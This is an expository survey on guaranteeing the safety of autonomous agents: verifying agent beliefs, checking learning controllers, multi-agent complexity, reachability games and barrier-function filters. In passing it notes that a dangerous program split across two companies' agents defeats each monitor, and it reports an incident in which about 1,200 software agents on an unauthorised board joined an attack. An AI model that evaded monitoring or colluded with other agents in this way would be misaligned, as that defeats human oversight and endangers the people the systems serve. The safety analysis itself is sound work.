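Researchers could not prove that a satellite always stays on its path, because gas escaping from a broken fuel line can push it off. They proved instead that if the satellite believes it has left the path, it will eventually intend to return. Some of their failed proofs were useful too. When they tried to prove that the satellite would always get back to its path, they discovered that a new order arriving during a repair could make it try to move to two places at once. They also wrote a program to fly an unmanned aircraft and checked it against three of Britain's Rules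 of the Air, including one that requires two aircraft approaching head-on to both turn right.

Fisher and colleagues point out that when authorities certify an aircraft, they usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep it safe, without examining the pilot's choices. With a program, engineers can examine those choices directly. They can also tell whether an agent took a dangerous action knowingly or because its information was wrong, a distinction that Fisher and colleagues consider crucial.

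A badly informed agent can pass verification by this method. A robot that always believes the corridor is clear satisfies □B¬bad even if it keeps hitting obstacles. The Waymo car that passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it the wrong answer could also satisfy the formula. Fisher and colleagues accept this weakness. They separate checking that an agent's choices are right given its beliefs from checking that those beliefs are accurate, and they verify only the choices.

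Someone else therefore has to justify the step from beliefs to facts. If the rescue robot's sensors detect every survivor and its motors work, the proof shows that either the robot will find the person or the area really is empty. The advantage is that the assumption about the sensors is now explicit. Dennis and colleagues warn that when engineers model the whole system at once, assumptions like this end up deep inside the model, where users and even the modellers may not notice them.

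### Learning after the proof

Fisher and colleagues did not examine learning in any detail, but Gordon (2000) had already done so for agents with simpler plans. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, whose title refers to Weld and Etzioni's theme, she asked how an agent could change its own plan while operating without losing the guarantees its designers had proved.

Each of Gordon's agents follows a plan in the form of a finite-state machine, a diagram of states with arrows between them. Her main example is a planetary lander that can receive samples from a rover, pause, or transmit data to Earth. The label on each arrow gives the actions, by the lander or by a rover it can observe, that move the lander from one state to the next. A plan has a property if every infinite sequence of actions it permits has that property.

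Before the agent goes into service, its designers write the plan or evolve it in simulation, then run a model checker on it. Once in service, the agent changes its plan one small step at a time and runs the check again after each change. If the check fails, the agent tries a different change or repairs the plan. But a full check may take longer than the agent can wait, so Gordon looked for changes that need no new check.

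Removing an arrow or narrowing its conditions never requires a new proof. Both changes only reduce the permitted sequences, so if every sequence had the property before, the remaining ones still have it. For example, if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete "transmit" from its plan without proving anything again.

Removing an arrow from a plan preserves even liveness properties, such as "every request gets a response". If the removal leaves the plan with no way to continue from some point, the plan permits no infinite sequence that goes there, so no such sequence can violate the property. But a plan that permits nothing satisfies every property, just as robots that never move avoid collisions. Gordon notes that the learner must check separately that the new plan is not useless.

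Other changes move a condition from one arrow to another, so that the same action leads somewhere else. Gordon proved that if such a change makes no new state or action reachable, it preserves every property of the form "this action never happens". It may not preserve properties of the form "whenever this happens, that eventually follows". For example, a rover's new plan might keep it beside the lander in a situation where it used to drive off. The rover does nothing forbidden, but it may stay forever and never do what it was supposed to do next.

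Adding an arrow or widening its conditions can permit new sequences, so these changes always carry some risk. Gordon designed incremental checks for them that cover only the part of the plan that has changed. If the property forbids an action and the learner adds a new action to an existing arrow, the check only tests whether the new action is the forbidden one, since the rest of the plan has already passed. For "eventually follows" properties, the check rejects the change if the new action could create a new obligation or replace an action that was fulfilling one, even though the required response might still come later.

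Gordon tested these checks on sets of three randomly generated plans with 45 states each, which combine into a joint plan with 91,125 states. When the learner widened an arrow's conditions, a full check of an "eventually follows" property took 2,871 seconds (about 48 minutes) on average. The incremental check took 6 millionths of a second, nearly half a billion times faster.

The comparison overstates the advantage of the incremental check, because the full check did much more work. The full check found more than 12,000 violations per run on average, and each one can trigger another long search, whereas the incremental check only accepts or rejects the change. In a related experiment with plans of the same size, the changes happened to cause no violations, and the full check took less than a second. The incremental check for forbidden actions was about 100,000 times faster than the full one,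 which is probably a better indication of the time saved.

Half of the incremental check's verdicts on "eventually follows" properties in the 45-state plans were also false alarms. These stop the agent from making some useful changes, although the check is fast enough for the agent to try many others. They do not make the agent unsafe, because the check never approves a change that breaks the property.

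### Why neural networks are different

Gordon's proofs work because she knows what each change does to the set of permitted sequences. Nobody has that knowledge for a typical neural network, which calculates actions from measurements using learned numbers called weights. A training step adjusts many weights at once, and each weight can affect the agent's actions in many states. If the medicine robot's network trains on stopping earlier for linen cages, its behaviour at doorways may change too. Training has no equivalent of removing a single arrow, so the old proof doesn't cover the new network. Kresse and colleagues give the risk of new failures as a reason not to simply retrain a controller that has failed verification.

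Fisher and colleagues' approach does not transfer easily either, because a neural network has no list of beliefs to inspect. Engineers can instead freeze the network and prove something about the frozen version. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a tool called CORA and distinguishes two kinds of verification. In open-loop verification, the tool examines the network's output on its own, for example to check that it still classifies a noisy image correctly. In closed-loop verification, the network controls something, such as a car that has to keep a safe distance for a certain time. This is harder because each action changes what the network receives next.

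Many closed-loop questions require showing that a function F(x) is positive for every state x in a region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading tool does this. The tool finds a linear function that never rises above F in the region, then finds that function's lowest value, which is easy because it always occurs at a corner of the region. If this value is positive, F is positive everywhere in the region. Otherwise, the tool splits the region into smaller pieces and tries again on each.

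A tighter bound can reduce the work needed for a proof. For example, let F(x) = x² − x + 0.3 for x between 0 and 1. Its true minimum is 0.05, so it is always positive. A crude method bounds each term separately. Since x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, it shows only that F is at least −0.7. If the method keeps halving the interval, it has to reach pieces of width 1/32 before it can prove that F is positive on all of them. The linear method uses the fact that x² is never less than x − 0.25, which proves that F is at least 0.05 without any splitting.

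For a real network, even the linear bounds are loose at first, so the tool has to split the problem into pieces. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor, which helps it handle larger problems than older solvers. But if a problem needed 32 pieces for each variable, two variables would need 1,024 pieces and six would need more than a billion. Li and colleagues' introductory examples have one or two state variables.

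The systems in other recent work are similarly small. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) learn a certificate instead of a controller. It is a barrier function, whose sign shows whether a state belongs to a safe set. Training usually penalises the network whenever it breaks the required condition, but the network may still break it in states that never came up in training.

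Strong and colleagues avoid this by dividing the state space into triangles, with a sampled state at each corner, and making the function linear within each triangle. They then enforce the condition at the corners with a margin large enough that it also holds everywhere inside the triangles. Calculating this margin requires an upper limit on how sharply the system's next state can change with small changes in its current state or the agent's action, and the guarantee fails if that limit is wrong. They demonstrated the method on systems with two state variables.

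Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, recovers some of what made Gordon's approach work. Its controllers are trained like other neural networks but can be converted exactly into logic circuits. The circuits divide the state space into a finite number of cells and assign one action to each. The method calculates step by step which states the system might reach. When it finds a possible failure, it looks for a different action that would avoid it. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an earlier change.

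Once it finds a safe alternative, the method changes the action in the relevant cells and leaves the controller unchanged elsewhere. It then repeats the check from the first step that the change could affect. Kresse and colleagues proved that the procedure always stops and that any controller it certifies is safe under the model, either for a fixed number of steps or indefinitely. The procedure can stop without an answer. They used it to repair unsafe controllers for three benchmark tasks: adaptive cruise control, docking in two dimensions and driving a car in two dimensions.

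These are much simpler problems than driving a car through a city using cameras. The guarantees also apply only to the frozen controller, so an agent that kept learning during use would need a new proof after every update. In all three papers, the equations for how the system moves take only the current state and the agent's own action as inputs.

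## Why do other agents make guarantees harder still?

Those equations are incomplete as soon as a second agent shares the environment. Engineers can sometimes treat the other agent as one more source of uncertainty, like a floor that may be wet. But unlike a floor, another agent can have goals, receive software updates, and change its behaviour in response to how the robot drove yesterday. Other agents cause several separate difficulties, and a method that deals with one often leaves the rest unsolved.

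### Joint states multiply

To check a property of a group of robots, a model checker has to search joint states, each of which lists the state of every robot. If each of n robots has k states, there are kⁿ joint states. A robot with 10 states is trivial to check, but 20 such robots have 10²⁰ joint states. A computer that examined a billion joint states per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all.

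Gordon notes that the time needed to check a property of a whole group grows exponentially with the number of agents. Good tools can check a system without visiting its states one at a time, and she cites a system with 10¹²⁰ states that researchers had checked by 1994. But many of these techniques apply only in restricted cases, and few run without human help.

No technique is likely to work in every case. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes a row of very simple agents, each of which remembers only four numbers and sends messages only to its neighbours. An engineer can check any one of them completely by going through a finite table. But each agent acts like one square of a computer's memory, so a row of them can carry out any computation that fits in that much memory. The row can then make a dangerous request only if the answer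 is "yes", so predicting whether it will ever make the request means predicting the answer. Franco and Gershenson prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists expect that no algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time.

### Planning for agents that see different things

Size also makes it harder to design policies for the robots. Suppose one designer writes the software for both robots and gives them the same goal, so neither has to deal with an unfamiliar agent. The designer asks whether some pair of policies will earn at least a certain reward within a fixed number of steps. The difficulty of this question depends on what the robots can see.

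| Agents | What they see | Complexity class | Time in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The whole state | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete | Exponential, with known exact methods |
| Two or more | Each a different part | NEXP-complete | Probably doubly exponential |

Exponential time grows like 2ⁿ with the size n of the problem, and doubly exponential time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 5, the first is 32 and the second is about 4 billion.

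Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved the result in the last row of the table in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013; result published in a journal in 2002) by turning a puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to cover a square grid with tiles of given types so that all neighbouring tiles match. In the planning problem, each of two agents sees a randomly chosen square of the grid and names a tile for it without knowing which square the other has seen. The agents lose a point if their answers could not belong to the same correct covering, for example because the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match.

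The agents can be certain of never losing the point only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct way to cover the whole grid. Picking two squares on a 1,024 by 1,024 grid takes only 40 coin flips, so a planning problem with about 40 steps can encode a puzzle with over a million squares.

The result applies to safety as well as efficiency. In this construction, the reward consists only of a penalty for a bad combination of actions, so the agents can score zero exactly when they can be sure of avoiding that combination.

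However, this result is about the worst case. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies easier classes of the problem, including useful ones that its algorithms solve in polynomial time. If robots share everything they see, instantly and without penalty, they are in effect a single agent and their problem belongs in one of the first two rows, but robots from competing manufacturers rarely share information this way.

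### No action is safe against everything

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it. In their example, a car boxed in by other cars has no such action, because if a neighbouring car swerves into it, it cannot escape by braking, accelerating or steering.

Every highway with more than two lanes leads to that position, so the car could avoid it only by staying parked, and even then another driver could reverse into the parked car.

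This means that in the formula "if φ then ψ", ψ cannot be "the car is never in a collision" if φ allows the other agents to do anything. Every guarantee against collisions in a shared environment assumes something about the other agents, even if the assumption is unstated. Assuming a limit on their speed may not be enough. The braking argument in the corridor assumed one, but the medicine robot still relied on the laundry robot to brake.

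A designer can also weaken ψ, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do when they promise only that the car never causes an accident. But they then have to define "cause", and their definition depends on what each driver may reasonably expect of the others.

### Others react to what the agent does

The hospital's record of 50,000 meetings without contact describes how two robots behave together. Suppose that in every meeting the medicine robot slowed down 3 metres away, and the laundry robot detected this and stopped. To save time, the medicine robot's maker then releases an update that keeps the robot at full speed until the gap is 1.5 metres. The laundry robot's software might classify a robot that isn't slowing down as one that is about to squeeze past, and keep going. The record is accurate, but it covers only the laundry robot's responses to the medicine robot's old software.

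Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a similar argument against relying on simulators. Suppose engineers have somehow shown that, for a driving policy π, the probability of an accident in the simulator differs from the probability on real roads by less than 10⁻⁹. They then replace π with a new policy π′, which has a 10⁻⁸ probability of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident. The old policy never did this, so the engineers never tested whether the simulated drivers would be confused too. If the simulated drivers carry on as normal, the simulator's estimate for π′ leaves out an accident risk ten times larger than the permitted error, although its estimate for π is still accurate.

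This proves only that evidence about one policy may not carry over to the next. How much carries over depends partly on how often the two policies differ. If they behave identically except in one hour of driving in a million, other road users have something new to react to only in that hour, so the update can add at most about one accident per million hours. That bound is low enough for a target of one accident per 10,000 hours, but a thousand times too high for Mobileye's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

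### Safe agents can be unsafe together

Suppose that one maker's robots always dodge to their left when they meet something head-on, and another maker's always dodge to their right. Each maker tests two of its own robots in a corridor and sees no collisions, because two robots that face each other and both dodge left, or both dodge right, move to opposite sides. When both kinds work in the same hospital, a left-dodging robot meets a right-dodging one. Since they face opposite ways, one robot's left is the other's right, so they both move towards the same wall and collide.

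A property is compositional if a group has it whenever each member has it alone. Franco and Gershenson prove that safety is not compositional, and that no list of approved agents can be exactly right. The corridor robots give a short version of the proof. Suppose a regulator wants a list such that two robots are safe together exactly when both are on it. Two left-dodgers are safe together, and so are two right-dodgers, so both types must be on the list. But then the list also approves pairing a left-dodger with a right-dodger, and those two collide.

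Franco and Gershenson conclude that the safety of a system cannot follow from the safety of the individual agents. This is slightly too strong. It holds if "safety" means safety in isolation, or if a regulator's list of approved agents has to allow every safe combination. But a regulator who can accept an overly strict list can approve only agents that dodge left. Every approved pair is then safe, although the regulator has also banned right-dodgers that would have been safe among themselves. Governments do much the same when they decide which side of the road people drive on.

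Rules that work for every pair of agents can still fail for three. In the simplest version of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' driving rules, each car ahead may impose an upper limit on a driver's acceleration, and the driver can satisfy all the limits by obeying the lowest. The researchers consider adding a rule that drivers should, as a courtesy, speed up a little when another car approaches fast from behind. A driver with one car braking ahead and another approaching fast from behind would then have to slow down and speed up at once. To resolve this conflict, an engineer would have to consider all the cars together, which means analysing their joint states again.

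Agents can also clash repeatedly. Johnson (2019), in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*, describes what happens when two people try to pass each other and keep stepping the same way. For pedestrians this is a nuisance, but a heavy vehicle may be unable to stop or change course in time. In Johnson's simulator demonstration, two decision-makers control a single vehicle. A person holds the accelerator down while a safety system repeatedly brakes for a stationary cyclist. The system uses a simplified model of how the car moves, and without extra precautions the car hits the cyclist.

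*NH-TTC* (2019) shows a milder case, in which two simulated robots have to swap sides and each takes full responsibility for avoiding the other. Both swerve, which clears the way, so both turn back towards their goals and are again on course to collide. They repeat this, moving jerkily, until they have passed each other. A common remedy is for each robot to make only part of the swerve, which works as long as the other makes the rest.

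Engineers have begun to search for such clashes automatically. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents EVITA, a tool that generates dangerous encounters between self-driving cars. In tests with Baidu's Apollo driving software, EVITA produced 53 collisions, 14 of them distinct. An earlier tool, DoppelTest, produced 30 collisions, 4 of them distinct, from a similar number of interactions. Because both tools are designed to find dangerous encounters, these figures do not measure how often such cars would crash on real roads. The tools can also miss dangerous encounters, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes auditing combined agents as an open problem with no established method.

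Separate ownership makes auditing harder. Franco and Gershenson show that anyone can split a dangerous program into two parts, neither of which behaves like the original. One part encodes the input, and the other decodes it and carries out the program's task. If a single agent runs both parts, its monitor has all the information it needs, but the calculation may be impossible. If two companies' agents run one part each, neither company's monitor has enough information, however much computing power it has.

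### Two programs that protect the same file

Weld and Etzioni's disk-cleaning program must keep every document on disk or on tape, but this constraint protects documents only if nothing else changes the files. Suppose a second program frees up space on the tape, and its careful owner gives it the same constraint.

At noon, the disk program copies paper.tex to tape and checks that the copy is there. At 12:05, the tape program looks for copies it can wipe. It wipes the copy of paper.tex, which does not violate the constraint because the original is still on the disk. At 12:10, the disk program deletes the original, relying on the check it made at noon.

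The document is gone, although either program working alone would have preserved it. The tape program never violated the constraint, and the disk program violated it only because its information was ten minutes old. Giving both programs the same definition of harm did not prevent the loss.

Security engineers call this kind of gap "time of check to time of use", and *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies it in agents built on language models. If the disk program checked the tape again at 12:09, it would catch this case, but the tape program could still act between the new check and the deletion. To close the gap, the disk program needs a lock that stops anyone from wiping the tape copy until the deletion is over. The lock works only if the tape program respects it or the tape system enforces it. Locks can also cause a deadlock if each program locks one copy and waits to lock the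 other.

### Others learn

An assumption about another agent may be true when an engineer checks it and false a month later. Suppose the laundry robot learns from experience and earns a reward for fast deliveries. At first it brakes as soon as it detects the medicine robot. But the medicine robot always stops in good time, so braking a little later saves the laundry robot a second and carries no penalty. The proof requires the laundry robot to brake before the gap closes to 1.4 metres, but over the following weeks it learns to brake later and later until it no longer does. The medicine robot's software has not changed; the laundry robot has adapted to how reliably the medicine robot stops.

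Learning also makes a record of use go out of date. By the rule of three, 50,000 meetings without a collision show with 95% confidence that the robots collide in fewer than 6 of every 100,000 meetings. But if they meet 50 times a day and the laundry robot updates its policy every night, at most 50 of those meetings involve the current policy. Those 50 alone show only that the collision rate is below about 6%. The older meetings still count as evidence if the nightly changes are small, but an outsider can't tell whether they are.

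Gordon's method of checking again after each change takes more work with several agents. Even if only one agent has learned something, one of them has to combine everyone's current plans into a new joint plan and check it. Her rovers and lander can do this because they belong to the same mission and can share their plans. The laundry robot's maker has no reason to send each new policy to a competitor, and the competitor could not do much with the policy if it is a neural network.

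When both agents learn, each adapts to an earlier version of the other. Suppose the left-dodger and the right-dodger bump into each other all day at the west wall, and both retrain overnight on the day's record. Each learns that the other goes west and switches to the east. The next day they bump into each other at the east wall.

### Failures spread

A guarantee about one system often depends on another system working. When that other system fails, every guarantee that depends on it lapses at once. Gordon gives the example of a power and telephone failure in New York in September 1991. In her account, the telephone company AT&T tried to help the overloaded electricity utilities by connecting its own generators to the local grid. This caused a power overload, and AT&T lost its own power. Its regional network broke down, and then communications failed across the country. Air traffic control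 failed too, which shut down air travel nationwide. Gordon expected software agents to increasingly make such adjustments automatically.

Newspaper reports from the time contradict several parts of this story. AT&T took a switching centre in Lower Manhattan off the grid on 17 September, rather than adding power to the grid. It did so at the request of the utility Consolidated Edison, under an agreement for days of high demand. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*, the transfer took place at 10 a.m., but a faulty rectifier stopped the backup generators from starting. The centre switched automatically to a battery that could last about six hours. Alarms went off, but nobody noticed them until workers tried to return to public power at 4:30 p.m. The battery ran out before they could fix the problem.

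The Federal Communications Commission later found that the alarm system was in disrepair. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Ordered to Doublecheck Faulty Systems* (1991) reports that everyone who normally monitored the system was away training on its replacement. The failure disrupted about 5 million calls, cut off 80% of the Federal Aviation Administration's phone circuits, and delayed or cancelled 1,174 flights, affecting 85,000 passengers.

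Air travel did not stop nationwide, though. Airports across the country held flights bound for New York's three main airports, and many other flights ran late. But the aviation authority said the trouble with flight data was limited to the New York area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Power Failure Paralyzes 3 N.Y. Airports* (1991). Radar still worked, so controllers could guide planes in the air to a safe landing. A software fault had caused a nationwide AT&T failure in January 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Tells FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future*. Gordon's account may have merged the two events.

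The corrected story is weaker evidence about agents that adapt to one another, because no well-meant adjustment overloaded the grid and most of the mistakes happened inside one company. It still shows how far a failure can spread. Consolidated Edison's plan for hot days relied on AT&T's generators, and air traffic controllers relied on AT&T's lines. Banks, in turn, relied on the airports. American Banker's *Phone Outage in N.Y.C. Delays Check Clearing* reports that the New York Federal Reserve flew cheques out of Teterboro in New Jersey, and that this service was delayed until after midnight. To guarantee when its cheques would clear, a bank would have had to assume that a rectifier in a telephone building would keep working.

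Agents that exchange messages can also pass bad behaviour to each other directly. Franco and Gershenson compare this to the spread of an infection. They cite a recent hacking incident in which about 1,200 software agents shared an unauthorised message board, and most of those active on it joined an attack.

### What to assume about the others

A designer has to assume the worst of the other agents, assume that they follow rules, or assume that predictions of their behaviour are accurate. The choice affects even simple things, such as how closely one car can follow another.

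Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), and the rear car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It travels 15 metres before it starts to brake and another 75 before it stops, 90 metres in total.

In the worst case, the front car stops instantly, so the rear car has to stay 90 metres behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this means treating every car ahead as if it were standing still, and that traffic could not flow normally. With cars 5 metres long, the lane would carry about 1,100 cars an hour. Similarly, a robot that assumed the worst of everyone in a crowd might never find a safe moment to move.

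Now suppose a rule forbids drivers to brake harder than 8 metres per second squared. The front car then travels at least 56 metres before stopping, so a gap of 34 metres is enough, and the lane can carry nearly 2,800 cars an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set values like this one. But the guarantee no longer holds if the driver in front brakes harder than the rule allows.

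A designer could instead study recordings of traffic and predict that the front car will brake no harder than 6 metres per second squared 999 times out of 1,000. The gap can then shrink to 15 metres, but the guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and only while people keep driving as they did in the recordings, even with a robot 15 metres behind them.

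## What can be guaranteed if others may do their worst?

A designer who cannot predict the other agents may still know what they can physically do. The maker of the medicine robot might know the top speed of the other robots in the hospital but nothing about their software. To find out what it can guarantee, the maker has to solve a game in which the medicine robot chooses actions to avoid a collision and the other robot chooses any action within its limits to cause one. The safe set consists of the states from which the medicine robot can always avoid a collision.

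A worst-case guarantee is useful even though the laundry robot is not hostile. If the medicine robot can succeed despite the most harmful behaviour the laundry robot is capable of, it is also safe when the laundry robot is careless or faulty, or has recently learned something new.

### The game in symbols

Control theorists call this approach Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The state x changes according to

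dx/dt = f(x, u, d),

where u is the robot's own action and d, the "disturbance", is everything it does not control, which here means the other robot's action. A function ℓ(x) gives the safety margin in state x, such as the distance between the robots minus the smallest distance allowed. The robot has failed if ℓ(x) drops to zero or below.

*DualGuard MPPI* (2025) scores an encounter by the lowest margin between now and some end time T. The robot picks u to maximise this score, and the other robot picks d to minimise it. The value function V(x, t) is the score when both play their best. If V is positive, the robot can keep its margin positive until time T whatever the other does. The remaining states form the losing set, now with an opponent, which *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) calls the "backward reachable tube".

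The result depends on which robot may react to the other. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021) defines the losing states as those where some disturbance defeats every control. Read literally, this means the other robot commits to its whole path first, so the medicine robot could see which side it had chosen and take the other. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) uses a more cautious rule, under which the disturbance can depend on everything the robot has done so far but not on what it will do next, so the other robot may copy its every sidestep.

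Under this rule, V solves the equation

min{ ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d), ℓ(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x).

Here ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. If the worst moment is still to come, the left-hand term is zero, because V stays constant while both sides act optimally. If the worst moment is now, the right-hand term is zero, because V equals the present margin. The calculation starts at time T and runs backwards. The safest action in any state is then the u that achieves the maximum.

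In one dimension we can solve the game by hand. Suppose parked beds have narrowed the corridor to a single lane, the robots can change speed instantly, and ℓ is the gap minus 1 metre. The other robot's worst action is to advance at its top speed s, and the medicine robot's best reply is to reverse at its own top reversing speed r. If r is at least s, the medicine robot is safe from any starting gap above 1 metre. Otherwise,

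V = gap − 1 − (s − r)(T − t).

If s is 3 metres per second and r is 1, the medicine robot must start more than 21 metres from the other robot to avoid being reached for 10 seconds. If it cannot reverse, a robot that keeps approaching will eventually reach it from any distance.

### Why grids fail

Few games have such a short answer, so a program usually lays a grid over the state space and calculates V at every point. With 100 points per dimension, a robot described by two position coordinates, a heading and a speed needs 100⁴ values, or 100 million, which a laptop can store easily. Two such robots need 100⁸ values, which take up 80 million gigabytes at eight bytes each.

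Describing only how one robot is placed relative to the other reduces the eight dimensions to five and the table to 80 gigabytes. But a third robot adds four dimensions, which makes the table 100 million times larger. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a standard tutorial, concludes that this growth makes applying the method directly intractable in most cases.

Researchers can replace the grid with a neural network that approximates V, as in *DeepReach* (2020). *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) reports that learned versions now handle tens of state variables and sometimes hundreds. But the guarantee may not hold for an approximation, because a network that gives a slightly positive V in a losing state misclassifies that state as safe. Engineers therefore need a separate check while the robot is running.

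### The least change to a proposed action

Most robots already have a controller that gets them to their destinations, and their makers would rather not rewrite it. The makers can instead add a safety filter, which checks each action the controller proposes and changes any that would take the robot out of the safe set. The simplest kind, which Oh and colleagues call a last-resort filter, does nothing while V is positive and takes over completely when V reaches zero. It restricts the controller as little as possible, but it intervenes suddenly.

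A control barrier function gives a smoother filter and needs no table of V. It is a function h(x) that is non-negative on the safe set. To keep the robot inside, h must not fall when it is already zero. The barrier condition also limits how fast h may fall before that:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. If h falls as fast as the condition permits, it follows the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which gets ever closer to zero without reaching it. Any slower fall keeps h above that curve. A robot that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition therefore never leaves it.

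For many machines the dynamics have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, so that the action enters linearly. By the chain rule, dh/dt is then ∇h · f(x) + ∇h · g(x)u, and the barrier condition becomes a linear constraint on u. If the controller proposes the action û, the filter solves

minimise |u − û|² subject to ∇h · f(x) + ∇h · g(x)u ≥ −αh.

The filter returns û if it meets the constraint, and otherwise the nearest action that does. Finding that action means solving a quadratic program, which takes a computer milliseconds, and the filter does not have to simulate the future. The hard part is finding, beforehand, a function h for which every safe state has a permitted action. Oh and colleagues point out that V qualifies if it is smooth enough, and that it protects the largest possible safe set. Other choices of h generally protect a smaller one.

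In the single-lane corridor, let h be the gap minus 1 metre and let α be 1 per second. Since h falls at the speed at which the robots approach each other, the condition is that this speed, in metres per second, may not exceed h in metres.

When the gap is 5 metres, h is 4. If both controllers propose 3 metres per second, the closing speed would be 6, which is 2 metres per second over the limit. A filter that controls both robots makes the smallest total change by slowing each by 1 metre per second, so each advances at 2. If they keep closing at the limit, the gap is about 2.5 metres after one second, 1.5 after two and 1.03 after five.

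Now suppose that the other robot has no filter and keeps going at 3 metres per second. When the gap is 5 metres, the medicine robot may still advance at 1 metre per second. About 0.7 seconds later, the gap is 3 metres and h is 2, so the medicine robot has to retreat at 1 metre per second. If it cannot reverse, the best it can do is stop. The gap then closes at 3 metres per second, above the limit of 2, and falls below 1 metre two-thirds of a second later.

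The solution of the game shows that a robot without a reverse gear had already lost the game at 5 metres. The filter still found a permitted action there because it checked the condition only for the present moment and the other robot's present speed. A worst-case guarantee requires the condition to hold in every state of the safe set, for every speed the other robot might choose. If the other robot can move at up to 3 metres per second, the medicine robot's speed may not exceed h − 3, so it must be able to reverse at 3 metres per second when h reaches zero.

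### Certificates for teams of robots

Real robots cannot change speed instantly, so h has to allow for braking. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, built such a function for every pair in a team. If two robots can brake at a₁ and a₂, are a distance D apart and must stay at least D_s apart, their closing speed v is safe as long as

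v ≤ √(2(a₁ + a₂)(D − D_s)).

This is the stopping-distance formula with both robots braking and no reaction time. The function h is the right-hand side minus v. It includes only motion along the line between the robots, so they may pass each other side by side at full speed. Here h may fall no faster than γh³, instead of αh, and the designer again chooses γ. Each pair of robots adds one linear constraint, and a quadratic program finds the accelerations that satisfy the constraints and are closest to those the robots' controllers compute.

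A central computer's workload would grow with each robot added, so Wang and colleagues also divide each pair's constraint between the two robots in proportion to their maximum accelerations. Each robot then solves its own small problem, and the pair stays safe when the two parts add up to the original constraint.

Wang and colleagues proved that a robot can safely underestimate how hard its neighbour can brake, because it then keeps more distance than necessary. It can start with the lowest plausible estimate and raise it as it observes the neighbour manoeuvring. The robots can also use different values of γ. One with a high value heads almost straight for its goal while the other goes around, and the researchers suggest using this to give some robots priority, like ambulances in traffic.

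The researchers simulated six robots of two sizes that had to swap places across a circle. The robots' controllers ignored collisions, so without the filter all six would have met in the middle. With the filter, they all got across. The researchers then tested it on three small Khepera III robots and one larger Magellan Pro, which exchanged places across a rectangle. The small robots can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and the large one at only 0.5. The small ones turned aside while the Magellan kept moving forward, and all four reached their goals. The proof assumes robots that can accelerate in any direction, a model that these wheeled robots follow only approximately.

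The guarantee also assumes that both robots run the filter, so it does not cover the worst case. If the gap between a Khepera and the Magellan is closing at 1 metre per second and both brake, they need 0.2 metres beyond the safety distance. If the Magellan accelerates towards the Khepera instead, the Khepera can slow the approach by only 1.5 metres per second squared, and needs 0.33 metres. A larger margin could therefore protect the Khepera from a hostile Magellan, but the Magellan could not protect itself from a hostile Khepera, which can accelerate four times as hard. If the Khepera also had the higher top speed, no starting gap would be large enough.

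Wang and colleagues report that constraints can conflict in a crowd, leaving the quadratic program with no solution. In the single-lane corridor, suppose the medicine robot has one robot 3 metres ahead, approaching at 3 metres per second, and another standing 1.5 metres behind. The constraint for the robot ahead requires the medicine robot to reverse at 1 metre per second or faster, but the constraint for the robot behind limits its reversing speed to 0.5 metres per second.

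If every robot ran the filter and could stop instantly, the constraints would never conflict, because standing still would satisfy them all. Conflicts come from momentum and from agents that do not cooperate. Wang and colleagues designed their function to steer robots back into the safe set if they leave it, but accept that safety-critical systems would need certificates that always have a solution.

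### Deadlock

As the two filtered robots approach each other in the single lane, the gap between them shrinks towards 1 metre and their speeds fall towards zero. Both controllers keep commanding forward motion, and both filters keep reducing the commanded speed to almost zero, so neither robot gets past.

Wang and colleagues also saw such standoffs, which Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019) analysed in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*. They define a robot as deadlocked if it is standing still away from its goal and its filter outputs zero acceleration although its controller proposes a nonzero one. They proved that two deadlocked robots always stand exactly the safety distance apart. For each robot, the controller's pull towards the goal cancels the filter's push away from the neighbour.

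Two robots in open space can deadlock only if they and their goals lie on one line. Such states are so small a part of all states that a small random nudge usually frees the robots. But a nudge can break the safety constraint, and the robots can get stuck again. In a single lane, the walls keep everything on one line, so two robots that have to swap places get stuck every time.

Larger teams can get stuck in many more ways. In simulations, Grover and colleagues counted 4 deadlocked arrangements of three robots and 18 of four. Their lower bound on the number of such arrangements for N robots is (N + 1)(N − 1)!/2, which is about 2 million for ten robots.

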